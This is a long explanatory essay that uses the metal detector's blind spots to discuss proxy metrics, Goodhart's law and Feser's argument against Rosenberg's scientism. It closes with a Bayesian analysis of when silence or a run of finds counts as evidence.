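# The metal-detector analogy: how measuring tools and proxy metrics miss whole classes of causes

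## How a metal detector works and what it cannot register

A metal detector finds metal reliably, but it is as quiet over wood, paper and plastic as over empty ground. Someone who searched a field with nothing else would get a good inventory of its metal and no information about its other contents. In *Reading Rosenberg, Part II* (2011), the philosopher Edward Feser used this comparison to argue that the success of physics does not show that physics describes everything real. People miss things in a similar way when they judge something by a number that covers only part of it, such as a hospital by its waiting times or a person's health by a step count. How far the comparison applies depends on the physical reason the detector stays quiet over other materials.

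### From coil to alarm

The search-head of a metal detector, the flat disc at the end of the handle, contains a coil of wire. *Metal detector handbook for humanitarian demining* (Guelle, Smith and colleagues, 2003), a manual for people who clear landmines after wars, describes what happens when the operator switches the detector on. A circuit drives an electric current through the coil, which produces a magnetic field around it called the primary field. The current comes in pulses or rises and falls in a smooth wave, usually repeating between 1,000 and 50,000 times a second, so the field keeps changing too.

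A changing magnetic field induces a voltage in anything within it, and a faster change induces a larger voltage. In a material that conducts electricity, this voltage drives loops of current called eddy currents. These currents produce their own magnetic field, the secondary field, which induces a small voltage in the search-head's coil or, in some models, in a separate receiving coil. The circuit measures that voltage and sounds an alarm when it rises above a threshold, which is set just high enough to keep the detector quiet where there is no metal.

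The primary field also magnetises ordinary steel, which then adds its own magnetic field to the signal. Copper, brass and aluminium are not magnetic, but a detector still finds them through eddy currents alone.

A metal detector registers a coin, a key or the firing pin of a mine as a change in voltage, which it converts into a sound. An experienced operator can judge something about the object and its position from that sound, according to Bruschini in *Metal Detectors for Humanitarian Demining*, but the detector itself cannot tell a mine from scrap.

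### Why wood gives no signal and a pin gives too little

Dry wood, paper and plastic are insulators, so the primary field passes through them but induces practically no eddy currents, which leaves practically no secondary field for the coil to pick up. Guelle and colleagues list conductivities of 59 million siemens per metre for high-purity copper, 1 to 1.75 million for stainless steel, 3 to 5 for sea water, 0.001 for fresh water, and 0.0001 or less for dry soil. Plastic and dry wood are lower still. Moisture matters because salt water conducts well enough for a wet beach to set off the alarm.

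Adjusting the instrument's controls does not make it register wood. More amplification multiplies the voltage that comes back, but the wood has added nothing to that voltage. A lower threshold lets soil or stray electrical noise trigger the alarm, as often over bare ground as over a buried plank. Makers of early mine detectors kept metal out of the search-head by building it from wood, and later from Bakelite, a hard plastic, because these materials could sit beside the coil without interfering.

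Metal detectors can also respond to some things that are not metal. Rust does not conduct, but it is magnetic and can produce a signal, as can soil rich in iron minerals. In such soil, even a plastic object can have an indirect effect, because it displaces some of the magnetic earth and certain detectors respond to the gap, much as they respond to cracks in sun-baked ground. The plastic itself contributes nothing, so an empty hole of the same shape would have the same effect. Guelle and colleagues warn deminers not to rely on this effect.

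An instrument's detectable class is the kinds of things it responds to. For a metal detector, this is anything that conducts well enough or magnetises strongly enough, or "metal" for short. A missed class is a kind of thing the instrument does not respond to, so the reading is the same whether or not that kind of thing is present. In ordinary ground, a metal detector's missed classes include wood, paper and plastic.

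A very small piece of metal may also fail to set off the alarm, but for another reason. Eddy currents do flow in it and it does have a secondary field, only one too weak to lift the voltage past the threshold. Distance weakens the signal quickly. For a round coil of radius R, Bruschini gives the strength of the primary field at a distance z straight out from the centre as proportional to

1 / (R² + z²)^(3/2)

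Far from the coil, the magnetic field it produces falls with the cube of the distance. For a coil with a radius of 10 centimetres, about the usual size for demining, moving a small object from 5 centimetres away to 20 cuts the field that reaches it to an eighth. The object's own field weakens by the same factor on its way back to the coil, so the returning signal drops to one sixty-fourth.

Detection depends on an object's shape as well as its size. The currents have plenty of room to circulate in a gram of aluminium foil lying flat under the coil, but hardly any in the same gram drawn out into a long thin pin pointing at the coil. Guelle and colleagues therefore consider the weight of metal alone a poor guide to what a detector will find.

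Better engineering or a closer pass can detect many of these faint objects. The demining detectors that Bruschini describes respond to a fraction of a gram of metal at shallow depth, and can find mines containing very little metal down to about 10 or 15 centimetres. An even better receiver would find smaller pins and deeper coins, but it still would not detect wood.

### Three kinds of error

It follows that a detector can mislead its user in more than one way, and a single figure for "accuracy" hides the difference.

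A metal detector can miss metal objects that it is able to detect. When an object is buried near the greatest depth at which the detector can find it, it produces a signal only if it lies within a small area under the middle of the search-head. An operator who moves the head too far forward between sweeps can skip that area and hear nothing, even though the detector is working properly. Sensitivity is the probability that an instrument signals when a given kind of thing is present. (Deminers use the word for the distance at which a detector responds, a related but different quantity.) Shorter steps between sweeps raise the sensitivity to deep objects, and sweeping the ground again gives another chance to find them.

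A false alarm is a signal when nothing of the detectable class is present. For example, a high-voltage power line can induce a voltage in the coil directly and set off the alarm over ground with no metal in it. By this definition, a rusty nail is not a false alarm. Bruschini writes of 100 to 1,000 false alarms for every real mine on most battlefields, but these come from shrapnel, cartridge cases and other scrap, which a metal detector should register. Humanitarian deminers often have to remove all metal from the ground, and Guelle and colleagues report that these deminers generally do not regard a piece of metal as a false alarm.

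A few modern mines contain no metal. Very few of them ever came into use, but deminers have found some with explosive-sniffing dogs or by digging up the ground; the handbook mentions one model, the M1 APD 59, in Lebanon and Angola. A metal detector normally gives the same reading over such a mine as over clean soil, however many times it passes. The detector's record does not reveal the problem either, because a detector that has found every scrap of metal in a field has a perfect score whether or not the field also contains mines without metal.

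### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

The nail and the metal-free mine cause trouble only because the deminer wants something other than metal. What an investigator wants to find or improve is the target, as distinct from what the instrument registers. In demining the target is explosive devices. (Detector manuals use "target" for the piece of metal under the coil, a different sense of the word.)

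A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a target that is harder to measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expresses the relation with two functions of a system's state s. G(s) is how well the state meets the real goal, and M(s) is the number that someone can observe. The person in charge does not know enough to act on G(s) and so acts on M(s), for instance by accepting only states where M(s) reaches a cut-off c.

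People often use step count as a proxy for health because health is hard to measure, steps are easy to count, and people who walk more tend to be fitter. But a step counter registers only steps. Someone who swims for an hour with the device left in a locker can finish the day with the same count as someone who spent the morning in bed. Sleeping well and giving up smoking don't add to the count either.

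Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It goes back to *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper on British experience by Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and began to set policy by the quantity of money, which they hoped they could manage. Money can be totalled in several ways, depending on which deposits are counted alongside cash, and each country chose the total that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

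Goodhart grants in a later account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), that some of that was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974. Remarkably, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the totals that the central banks had chosen to control. Goodhart therefore remarked at a conference in Sydney that a regular pattern in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

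McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference work that plausibly attributes the collapse to how easily financial institutions devise new types of assets. If the authorities limit one kind of deposit, banks can offer another that serves customers much as before but isn't counted in the official total. Growth in the total then slows while spending continues.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her article *'Improving ratings'* (1997) dealt with the auditing of British universities and drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law* that Strathern was writing about examination performance. Here and in the definition above, "target" means the figure that people have to hit, which is a proxy for what they ultimately want.

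### Reading a number and acting on it

A missed class and Goodhart's law can both leave a healthy-looking number with something wrong behind it, but they arise under different conditions. A missed class misleads anyone who reads the instrument. A doctor who concludes from the swimmer's step count that the swimmer takes no exercise is wrong, even though nobody has tried to influence the count and the swimmer may not know that the doctor looked.

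Goodhart's law applies only when someone acts on the reading. Suppose an insurer offers a discount for 10,000 steps a day. Some customers walk more. Others shake the phone, clip the counter to the dog, or replace their morning swim with a walk because swimming doesn't count toward the discount. Step counts rise but become a less reliable measure of health. If the insurer withdraws the discount, much of this distortion may fade, but the counter will still not register swimming.

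Manheim and Garrabrant show that selecting on a metric can make it misleading even when nobody cheats. In their simplest model, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, so someone who picks only the cases with the highest M selects for high noise as well as high G. An insurer that quietly accepted only the applicants with the highest counts would get many healthy people, but also some with faulty counters, and the group would be less healthy than expected from its counts. The metric in this model includes every part of the goal, so the error comes from selection rather than from a missed class of causes.

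The two problems combine when people try to improve a number that leaves out part of what they want. They may then put less effort into the part it leaves out, as happened with the morning swim.

If an instrument has made many finds, how much, if anything, does that show about the things it can't detect? Why do its users so easily forget that those things exist? What has revealed whole classes of overlooked causes in the past? When a number measures only part of a target, how far can people optimize it before they lose the rest? Would more effort with the same method ever have captured what it missed?

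## Feser's argument against scientism, and Eddington's fishing net before it

More than seventy years before Feser wrote about metal detectors, the British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington told a similar story about a fishing net. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), Eddington imagines a scientist who studies fish hauling a net out of the ocean and sorting the catch. The scientist concludes that, in general, no sea creature is less than two inches long and all sea creatures have gills. Both claims are true of everything in the net, and the scientist expects them to be true of every later catch.

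An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures that slip through the two-inch mesh. The scientist replies that anything the net cannot catch is outside the study of fish, and so isn't a fish.

This reply keeps the rule true by changing what it is about. "No fish is under two inches long" is false of the fish in the sea. It is true of the fish this net can catch, but it would be just as true in any other ocean. Eddington saw the quarrel in much the same way, with the onlooker talking about all fish and the scientist only about the catchable ones.

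### What Eddington wanted the net for

In Eddington's comparison, the catch stands for the knowledge that makes up physical science, and the net for the senses and ways of thinking that physicists use to get it. Eddington disagreed with the onlooker. He thought physicists are right to refuse to discuss uncatchable fish, because no observation could settle whether they exist. He then introduced a more tactful onlooker, who accepts the two-inch rule but suggests that it would be easier to work it out by measuring the net's mesh, which can be done before any fishing.

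Eddington hoped to do the same for physics. He believed he could work out the form of its basic laws, and even numbers such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, by studying how physicists observe. Laws reached this way would reflect the observers' own equipment, and he called them "wholly subjective."

In *Eddington, Physics and Philosophy*, an article written for the journal *Blackfriars* soon after the book came out, E. F. Caldin praised the physics but rejected this account of it. Some of Eddington's starting points need no experiments, such as the rules of logic and the definition of a physical observation as a measurement. Others are experimental findings, such as that light travels at the same speed for every observer and that energy passes only in separate packets. Caldin followed Eddington's calculation of the number of particles in the universe and noted that it gives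 no number without those findings. The laws therefore depend partly on what the world is like, as any well-tested theory does.

A two-inch mesh guarantees the rule about length but not the rule about gills, since the net could also catch a dolphin, which has none. If everything in the net has gills, the ichthyologist has learned something about the sea as well as about the net. A selective instrument can still give information about the things it selects, and Feser never denies this of metal detectors or of physics. He objects to the claim that the sea contains nothing except the catch, which is bolder than the ichthyologist's claim.

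### Rosenberg's case for physics

Feser was replying to Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University whose book *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011) defends scientism. Many people use that word as an insult meaning an exaggerated respect for science, but Rosenberg adopted it as the name of his own view. He holds that the methods of science are the only reliable way to know anything, that science already has the fundamentals right, and that a finished science will not look surprisingly different from today's. He also holds that physics explains chemistry and chemistry explains biology, so he calls physics "the whole truth about reality."

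Feser shortens Rosenberg's reasoning to two lines, but the original has more steps. It begins with the success of physics in prediction, explanation and technology. In *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009), a summary of the book for the National Humanities Center, Rosenberg argues that this success would be an inexplicable coincidence if what physicists say about the world were false. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument.

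Rosenberg then turns from the results of physics to its methods, which combine controlled experiment and careful observation with mathematical requirements on the form of a theory. He reasons that because the predictions are so accurate, the methods must be equally reliable, and that anyone who declares a subject off limits to them is guilty of special pleading.

Rosenberg also holds that "the physical facts fix all the facts." *A Guide to Reality, Part 4* (2013), a commentary on the blog Whereof One Can Speak, describes a thought experiment from his book in which the elementary particles in a region millions of light-years away are all arranged exactly as they are here. Rosenberg expects that region to contain the same rocks, the same music and the same people with the same memories, whatever its history. In *Reality bites*, a warm review of the book for Physics World, a physicist agrees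 with Rosenberg's picture of how the sciences fit together but admits that no one really knows how to derive chemistry and biology formally from quantum physics.

The rest of the case is historical. Since Newton, physicists have explained one thing after another without saying what anything is for. Living things long looked like an exception. Kant thought there would never be a Newton for a blade of grass, because physicists could not appeal to purposes and explaining living things seemed to require them. Then Darwin explained the fit between organisms and their surroundings by blind variation and natural selection. Rosenberg treats some 350 years of such successes as very strong evidence that the remaining puzzles will be explained without purposes too.

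Rosenberg denies free will, moral truth and a lasting self, conclusions that most admirers of science would resist. He also denies that people, strictly speaking, have beliefs, because he thinks one lump of matter cannot be "about" another. In the 2009 essay he lists dark matter, dark energy and the interpretation of quantum mechanics as open problems in physics, but he expects none of them to bring purposes back.

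Several philosophers doubted the starting point. In the comments that the National Humanities Center published on the essay (2009), Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, pointed out that Ptolemy's astronomy and Newton's physics also made impressive predictions before they ran into trouble. Rosenberg answered that his view relies on only two parts of physics, the exclusion of purposes and the second law of thermodynamics (roughly, that disorder increases overall), and that both have been secure for well over a century. Laudan was in effect questioning whether everything that sets off the detector is metal, which Feser is willing to assume.

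### The same argument about metal detectors

Feser sets his summary of Rosenberg beside an argument of the same shape:

| | Physics | Metal detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Nothing else that people call a source of knowledge can match physics for prediction and technology. | Nothing else has found as many coins and other metal objects in as many places. |
| Conclusion | So only what physics reveals is real. | So only what metal detectors reveal is real. |

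Both premises are claims that a method does its own job better than its rivals do. Metal detectors are better than spades and guesswork at finding metal, and physics is better than other subjects at precise prediction and at supporting the technology that depends on such prediction. Neither premise is about how well the method works for anything else.

The conclusions, however, cover everything that exists, so each argument needs a further premise, that the method would detect anything real. This is false of metal detectors, which miss wood and plastic. The argument about detectors therefore has a true premise and a false conclusion, which shows that arguments of this form are invalid. Someone can accept every success of physics and still reject Rosenberg's conclusion without contradiction.

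An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who runs a metal detector over a closed skip and concludes that the skip contains only metal may be right, even though the detector can't rule out wood. Feser's parallel likewise leaves open whether anything lies outside physics, so he needs other arguments to show that something does.

Restoring the steps that Feser left out strengthens Rosenberg's argument in one place, the record since Newton. The reliability of the methods doesn't help him, because a metal detector's many finds also show that its method is reliable, but only for metal. The record resembles a long series of disputes in which people swore that a buried object was wooden, and digging it up showed that it was metal painted brown. After enough of these, betting on metal would be sensible. Such a record can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and how much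 support it gives depends on how likely the same record would have been if purposes were real.

Feser also uses metal detectors to answer a complaint in Rosenberg's book. Rosenberg says that people who cry "scientism" happily rely on science when they visit a cardiologist or take their car to a mechanic. Feser parodies this with an imaginary *Metallicist's Guide to Reality*, which complains that opponents of "metallicism" never object to metal detectors when they have lost their car keys. Trusting a method to find car keys does not commit anyone to trusting it with everything. Feser's metallicist also demands to know what metal-detecting successes gardening, cooking and painting have had, which is Feser's reply to atheists who ask what technology philosophy or theology has ever produced.

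He had made the point a year earlier with a different instrument. In a 2010 essay for the online journal Public Discourse, he wrote that infrared night-vision goggles can show part of the world remarkably well. It doesn't follow that there is nothing else to see, or that only people in goggles are investigating the world rationally. Rosenberg makes both a claim about what exists and a claim about how people can come to know it, and the two are easy to confuse.

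### Why Feser thinks physics is selective

So far the parallel shows only that physics might leave something out. To argue that it does, Feser starts with the history of science. Early modern thinkers such as Bacon and Descartes wanted a practical science that would let people predict and control nature. Mathematics served that aim, so they set aside whatever it could not capture. They reclassified some of it as "secondary qualities," such as colours and tastes as people experience them, and left the rest to metaphysics.

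Rosenberg himself writes that physics since Newton has also "excluded" purposes and "bans" explanations that appeal to them. Feser focuses on these verbs because a ban is a decision about how to work, not a discovery about the world. If physicists have agreed to leave purposes out of their theories, the absence of purposes from those theories is no evidence that nothing has a purpose. Feser says that to think otherwise is to make a metaphysics out of a method, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher E. A. Burtt.

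Feser imagines someone designing a metal detector who ignores everything about objects except their electromagnetic properties. The detector responds to coins, keys and thumbtacks without distinguishing between them, but nobody concludes that there are no coins. On Feser's view, physics misses purposes the way this detector misses that an object is a coin, not the way it misses a plank or a plastic bottle altogether. Physicists could list every particle in the universe and still leave purposes out.

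Feser's idea of purpose covers more than plans in somebody's mind. He follows Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who held that ordinary causes point towards their typical effects. A struck match tends to produce flame rather than frost, and Feser thinks nobody can make sense of that regularity unless the match is in some way directed at flame.

Brandon, a reader commenting under Feser's essay, questioned the history that both philosophers rely on. The principle of least action picks out the path a moving body takes by comparing it with other paths the body might have taken. Physicists, including Pierre Maupertuis, who worked after Newton, at first took this for an obvious example of purpose in nature. If Brandon is right, the ban was looser than Rosenberg suggests, and at least one idea that physicists associated with purpose could be expressed mathematically.

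Feser also cites Bertrand Russell, a critic of religion. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell remarked that people often fail to realise how abstract the information in theoretical physics is. Its equations describe the structure of events and how they change, but not what changes. Similarly, someone who reads the written record of a chess game can follow every move without learning whether the pieces were ivory or plastic. Russell made an exception for events that happen to us, whose intrinsic character we do know. Feser takes this to mean events in our own conscious experience.

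Feser uses this remark to argue that physics leaves something out and also, by its own nature, implies a reality beyond its description. In his view, structure cannot exist by itself, so something must have the structure that physicists describe.

### Could anything escape physics?

A defender of scientism can reply that a metal detector responds to part of the world while physics covers all of it. Feser expected this reply and called it question-begging, since the two sides are arguing about whether physics covers everything. Moti Mizrahi's survey of the debate, *For and Against Scientism* (2025), quotes a similar complaint from John McDowell, who holds that nobody can fairly settle whether science reveals all of reality by admitting only scientific evidence. James Ladyman and colleagues argue instead that scientific institutions are the instruments with which people investigate reality,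 so any claim about reality should rest on what those institutions produce.

Feser's charge is fair against someone who merely asserts that physics covers everything, but not necessarily against someone who argues for it. Explicit Atheist (2015), an anonymous blog, offers such an argument in response to another article, in which Feser says that the inner nature of things "falls through physics’ methodological net." The blogger argues that if the universe had a purpose that showed in how it works, scientists could find it. For example, if the weather were better wherever people spent more time in Catholic churches, meteorologists would notice the pattern with the help of their thermometers.

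This does weaken the comparison with a metal detector. A plastic bottle can lie in dry soil without affecting the coil, but physicists can detect a much wider range of things. Anything that moved matter would make a prediction fail somewhere, and physicists look hard for such failures.

The argument works only against purposes that exert a force, though. Feser's purposes are supposed to explain why causes have the effects that physicists already observe, so a world with them and a world of bare regularities would give identical readings. The test with the churches therefore can't count against his view, but no measurement can count in its favour either, and Feser has to say how else anyone could know about purposes.

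### How would anyone know?

People know that metal detectors miss plastic because they can see and touch it. The philosopher Keith Parsons asked Feser for equivalent evidence in *Response to Prof. Feser’s Response to…etc (Part II)* (2014), on the website The Secular Frontier. They were debating whether matter needs God to keep it in existence, but the same problem arises for anything that physics supposedly leaves out.

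Feser had compared physics to the *Mona Lisa*. The painting shows no legs, and nobody concludes that the sitter had none. Parsons replied that this is only because we already know women generally have legs. Someone who saw a picture of one end of a creature from the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed with some very strange Cambrian animals, would have no idea whether the other end had legs. Parsons thinks we are in this position with electrons, because physics is our only access to what they are like. Inferring that something non-physical exists from the limits of physics is therefore an argument from ignorance, on his view.

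Feser can point to two other kinds of access, reasoning and experience. Russell's remark supplies the reasoning, since something must have the structure that physicists describe. Parsons doubts that the distinction makes sense for the most basic particles. In his view, an electron simply is its mass, charge and spin, rather than a thing that has them, so once physicists have listed them there is nothing left to describe. The metal-detector analogy doesn't help settle this metaphysical dispute.

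Experience is closer to plastic that one is already holding. A 2015 Townhall column, which credits Feser with the illustration, points out that the man who denies the existence of plastic is carrying a detector made mostly of plastic and rubber. Feser makes a similar argument against Rosenberg in *Scientia ad Absurdum*, his review of the book for *First Things*. Calling free will an illusion implies that a thought misrepresents the world. Feser argues that if thoughts are never about anything, they cannot be illusions, and scientific theories cannot be true.

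Rosenberg had already called this objection a trivial ploy in his reply to comments on his 2009 essay. He says that brains store information, but not as sentences about the world, and that it is up to neuroscientists to discover how. He also distrusts introspection, and one of his examples is blindsight, in which people can tell a thing's colour without consciously experiencing colour. Such cases give good reason to doubt what people report about how their minds work, but weaker reason to doubt that anyone has experiences or thoughts at all. Rosenberg's argument requires that stronger conclusion about thoughts.

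Even if we do have direct knowledge of purposes, science may still be able to study them. Richard Carrier, another atheist who commented on the essay, agreed with most of Rosenberg's facts but insisted that human purposes are real. He saw them as aims that arise from desires, which scientists can study with their ordinary methods. If he is right, purposes don't support Feser's argument.

Feser and Rosenberg both reject this middle position. They agree that if physics is the whole truth, nobody has thoughts or plans in the ordinary sense. Rosenberg accepts that physics is the whole truth and concludes that nobody has them, whereas Feser argues that people do have them, so physics can't be the whole truth. For anyone who accepts the if-then claim, the choice depends on whether they are more certain that physics is the whole truth or that people have thoughts and plans.

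### Adding more instruments

Deminers who suspect that a mine contains no metal can bring in dogs. Scientists also have more than one instrument, and they keep inventing more. Astronomers once had only visible light and now also have telescopes for radio waves and X-rays. A single detector that can find only a fixed class of things looks like a poor model of science, which keeps extending what it can detect.

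*Scientism Schmientism* (2020), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, defends scientism in this broad sense. It quotes a description of science as finding out which methods, instruments and forms of inference work. On this view, any method shown to work can become part of science. The post also uses the philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of science to a crossword, in which each answer gains support from the answers that cross it.

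Feser answers with a dilemma. If "science" means physics, chemistry and the like, then no experiment in those subjects has established scientism, so by its own standard nobody could know it. If "science" means any sound way of finding things out, then philosophy counts as science too, and scientism rules out nothing that Feser wants to keep. The broad definition makes scientism true by definition, much as the ichthyologist's definition of fish does for his claim, but it accepts the findings of any sound method rather than just one.

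Brian Leiter, a philosopher who shares much of Rosenberg's outlook, raised a related worry in the comments on the 2009 essay. Rosenberg relies on a rule against explanations that leave a huge coincidence unexplained. Physicists follow that rule, but they did not discover it by doing physics, so Leiter asked what status it has.

Broad scientism has a little more content than Feser suggests. A method would fail the crossword test if nobody could check its answers against anything else, and some claims to religious or mystical knowledge may rest on such a method. But Rosenberg cannot easily use the broad version, since he wants physics to be the whole truth. New instruments may not help him either. If Feser is right that physicists record only what they can express mathematically, a new telescope adds quantities to the record but still leaves out everything else.

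### Doing without purposes

Another defence of Rosenberg appeals to parsimony, or Ockham's razor, the rule that people should not assume more kinds of thing than their explanations require. Physicists have explained things without appealing to purposes since Newton. If they will probably continue to do so, then by this rule purposes are unnecessary and we should stop believing in them.

Feser thinks this argument is circular. Human action looks like an obvious case that we need purposes to explain, as when someone runs down the street to catch a bus. Rosenberg discounts such cases because, he says, physics has ruled purposes out. But the razor works only if physicists can explain everything without purposes, and Rosenberg cannot establish that by first excluding the cases that seem to require them.

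Rosenberg has a good answer for plants and animals. Darwin showed how a blind process could produce the fit between a beak and a seed, so biologists explained the fit rather than ignoring it. Rosenberg regards this as the model for explaining purposes away. Nobody has done the same for human thought. In *the mad dog naturalist*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Rosenberg says that after half a century of work, philosophers of psychology still have not figured out how thoughts can be about things. He concludes that thoughts are not about anything, but a reader could equally conclude that the explanation is missing something.

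Feser also denies that physicists do without purposes. He cites George Molnar, C. B. Martin and John Heil, philosophers with no religious motive, who hold that dispositions are "directed at" their effects. The fragility of a glass, for example, is directed at breaking. If every cause involves direction of this kind, then each law that physicists discover presupposes what Rosenberg says they have excluded. But a glass's tendency to break is very different from what most people mean by a purpose, and a physicist can calculate when the glass will break without deciding whether that tendency is directed at anything.

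Feser's charge of circularity does not apply to Parsons's more modest version of the argument from parsimony. Parsons grants that there may be more to reality than physicists describe, but he calls any particular addition gratuitous unless there is a reason to believe in it. He avoids the metallicist's mistake because he draws no conclusion about what does not exist. Someone who knows nothing about a beach except what a metal detector found there has no grounds for either asserting or denying that there is plastic under the sand.

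### The best knowledge, if not the only knowledge

Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, defends what he calls weak scientism, the view that scientific knowledge is the best knowledge we have. On this view, philosophers and historians also have knowledge, but of a lower grade. This is a less ambitious claim than what he calls strong scientism, the view that scientific knowledge is the only knowledge we have.

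This changes what the success of science has to prove. René van Woudenberg and colleagues object that science's comparative success comes nowhere near implying that science is the only route to knowledge. Feser makes the same point with his metal-detector analogy. Mizrahi agrees that success does not entail this, but he offers it as strong evidence that science is the best route to knowledge, not as proof that it is the only one.

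Feser's parallel does not refute Mizrahi's claim. Its premise is already that metal detectors are the best way to find metal, and someone could add without contradiction that they are the best detectors overall. But "best" needs a standard. Bernard Wills, a critic of Mizrahi, asked in what context science is better, and by what standard of value.

In *Weak Scientism Defended Once More* (2018), Mizrahi argues that scientific knowledge is better in quality, because it explains, predicts and gives practical control more successfully, and greater in quantity. He measures quantity by research output (the number of publications) and research impact (the number of citations). Using the Scopus database, he finds that between 1999 and 2017 physicists published on average 54,000 more works a year than either philosophers or literary scholars, and psychologists published 15,000 more.

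Counting publications also gives Mizrahi a way out of Feser's dilemma, but only if the counts measure knowledge. If the case for weak scientism rests on data about samples of research, it is a scientific case, and scientism then meets its own standard.

Wills thought the quantitative question was a side issue, but he mentioned hearing from a German professor that there were 40,000 monographs on Kafka from the first half of the twentieth century alone. Mizrahi searched the academic archive JSTOR and found fewer than 14,000 publications of any kind on Kafka since 1859. A search for "Standard Model," the leading theory in particle physics, returned nearly 972,000 results. That would be about one in thirteen items in an archive that also covers history, literature and economics, so many of the results presumably use the words "standard model" for something else.

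On quality, Wills and an earlier critic, Christopher Brown, accept that philosophers try to explain things, as scientists do. Mizrahi infers that the same criteria apply to both fields, and he lists unification, coherence, simplicity and testability. Wills replies that explanatory or predictive success outside science often takes forms that are not directly comparable with those in science. Testability is the criterion most open to this objection because it favours subjects whose claims lead to observations, much as a contest judged by the weight of metal recovered would favour people with metal detectors.

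Wills also mentions knowledge that never appears in journals, such as the crafts people have been learning for some three million years and the hundreds of correct predictions they made each day to survive. Mizrahi answers that this is irrelevant, because weak scientism is a thesis about academic research. The restriction is legitimate if he keeps to it, but it makes his claim much narrower than one about "the best knowledge we have." He excludes what a boatbuilder or a midwife knows, as the ichthyologist excluded the small fish his net couldn't catch.

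Even within universities, output and impact are proxies. A publication count goes up by one whether a paper reports a discovery, makes a mistake or repeats somebody else's result. Citations show that other researchers mentioned a work, sometimes to say that it was wrong. Departments that reward long publication lists also give their researchers a reason to split one study into several papers, which raises a field's output without adding to what anyone knows.

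## What a detector's finds and silences are evidence for

A reading supports a conclusion more strongly the less likely that reading would be if the conclusion were false. A metal detector nearly always beeps over a coin and rarely beeps over a plank, so silence is evidence that no coin is there, but not that no plank is there. We can use the same comparison to judge how much a long run of successes proves, including the record of physics since Newton that Rosenberg relies on.

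### A silent square

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone observes evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis H before observing the evidence E. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of observing E if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of observing E across all the hypotheses.

Suppose each square of a field holds at most one object. A square has a 10% chance of holding a metal object, a 10% chance of holding a non-metal object and an 80% chance of being empty. The detector has a 95% chance of signalling over a square with metal and a 2% chance of signalling over any other square.

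The detector may be silent over metal it has missed (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005), over a non-metal object (0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098), or over empty ground (0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784). These probabilities add up to 0.887, and dividing each by that sum gives the probability of each case after silence. The same steps give the probabilities after a signal.

| The square holds | Before the search | After silence | After a signal |
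|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.84 |
| A non-metal object | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

A likelihood ratio is one likelihood divided by another, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. For metal against empty ground, the ratio after silence is 0.05 / 0.98, or about 1 to 20, so silence is strong evidence against metal. For a non-metal object against empty ground, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.98, or 1, so silence favours neither. Empty ground is still eight times as probable as a buried plank, as it was before the search.

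The probability of a non-metal object nevertheless rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11, because metal has become much less likely and the probabilities of the other two possibilities rise proportionally. If a square could hold both metal and wood, and the two occurred independently, silence would leave the probability of wood at 0.10.

More passes barely help. If the detector's errors on each pass are independent, a second pass with no signal cuts the probability of metal to about 0.0003. The probability of a non-metal object rises slightly towards one in nine, its value once metal is ruled out, and further passes can't raise it above that.

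### Absence of evidence

If a signal would raise the probability of metal, silence must lower it, because the probability before the search is a weighted average of the probabilities after a signal and after silence. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence therefore conflicts with Bayes' rule when taken literally. It is exactly true only when the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for the plank and the empty ground.

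It can still be nearly true. A fossil midway in form between two living species is good evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is weak evidence against a shared ancestor, because few animals fossilise and collectors find only some of the fossils.

Suppose the detector signals over a small, deep pin with probability 0.05 instead of 0.95. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97, for a pin against empty ground. One silent pass is very weak evidence against a pin, but a hundred independent silent passes give a ratio of about 0.045, which is slightly stronger evidence than one silent pass gives against ordinary metal. For the plank, the ratio is still 1 after a hundred passes, because the detector is as likely to be silent over a plank as over empty ground.

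Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence only when people had strong reason to expect the evidence. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such reason, yet they still argue from what they have not found. Brewer thinks they are justified because arguing this way gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Similarly, deminers who hear nothing in a field thought to contain mines might check the batteries, the soil and the type of mine.

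That is good advice about what to do next, and it is compatible with the calculation above. Bayes' rule still applies when the chance of finding a fossil was small, but it then gives a missing fossil little weight.

### A hundred finds, all metal

Suppose a searcher with a metal detector has dug up a hundred objects, all of them metal. One onlooker concludes that everything buried in the field is metal, while another thinks half of it is wood or plastic. We can't tell from these finds who is right, because the detector would have found only metal in either case.

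The finds cannot settle this if the searcher dug only where the detector signalled and set aside any false alarms. As long as the field contains at least a hundred metal objects, a list of a hundred finds will consist entirely of metal objects whichever onlooker is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and more finds would not change it.

A hundred metal finds in a row would be much stronger evidence if they came from digging at random, without the detector. If half the buried objects were non-metal, the chance that the first hundred would all be metal is 0.5¹⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so the second onlooker would have to concede.

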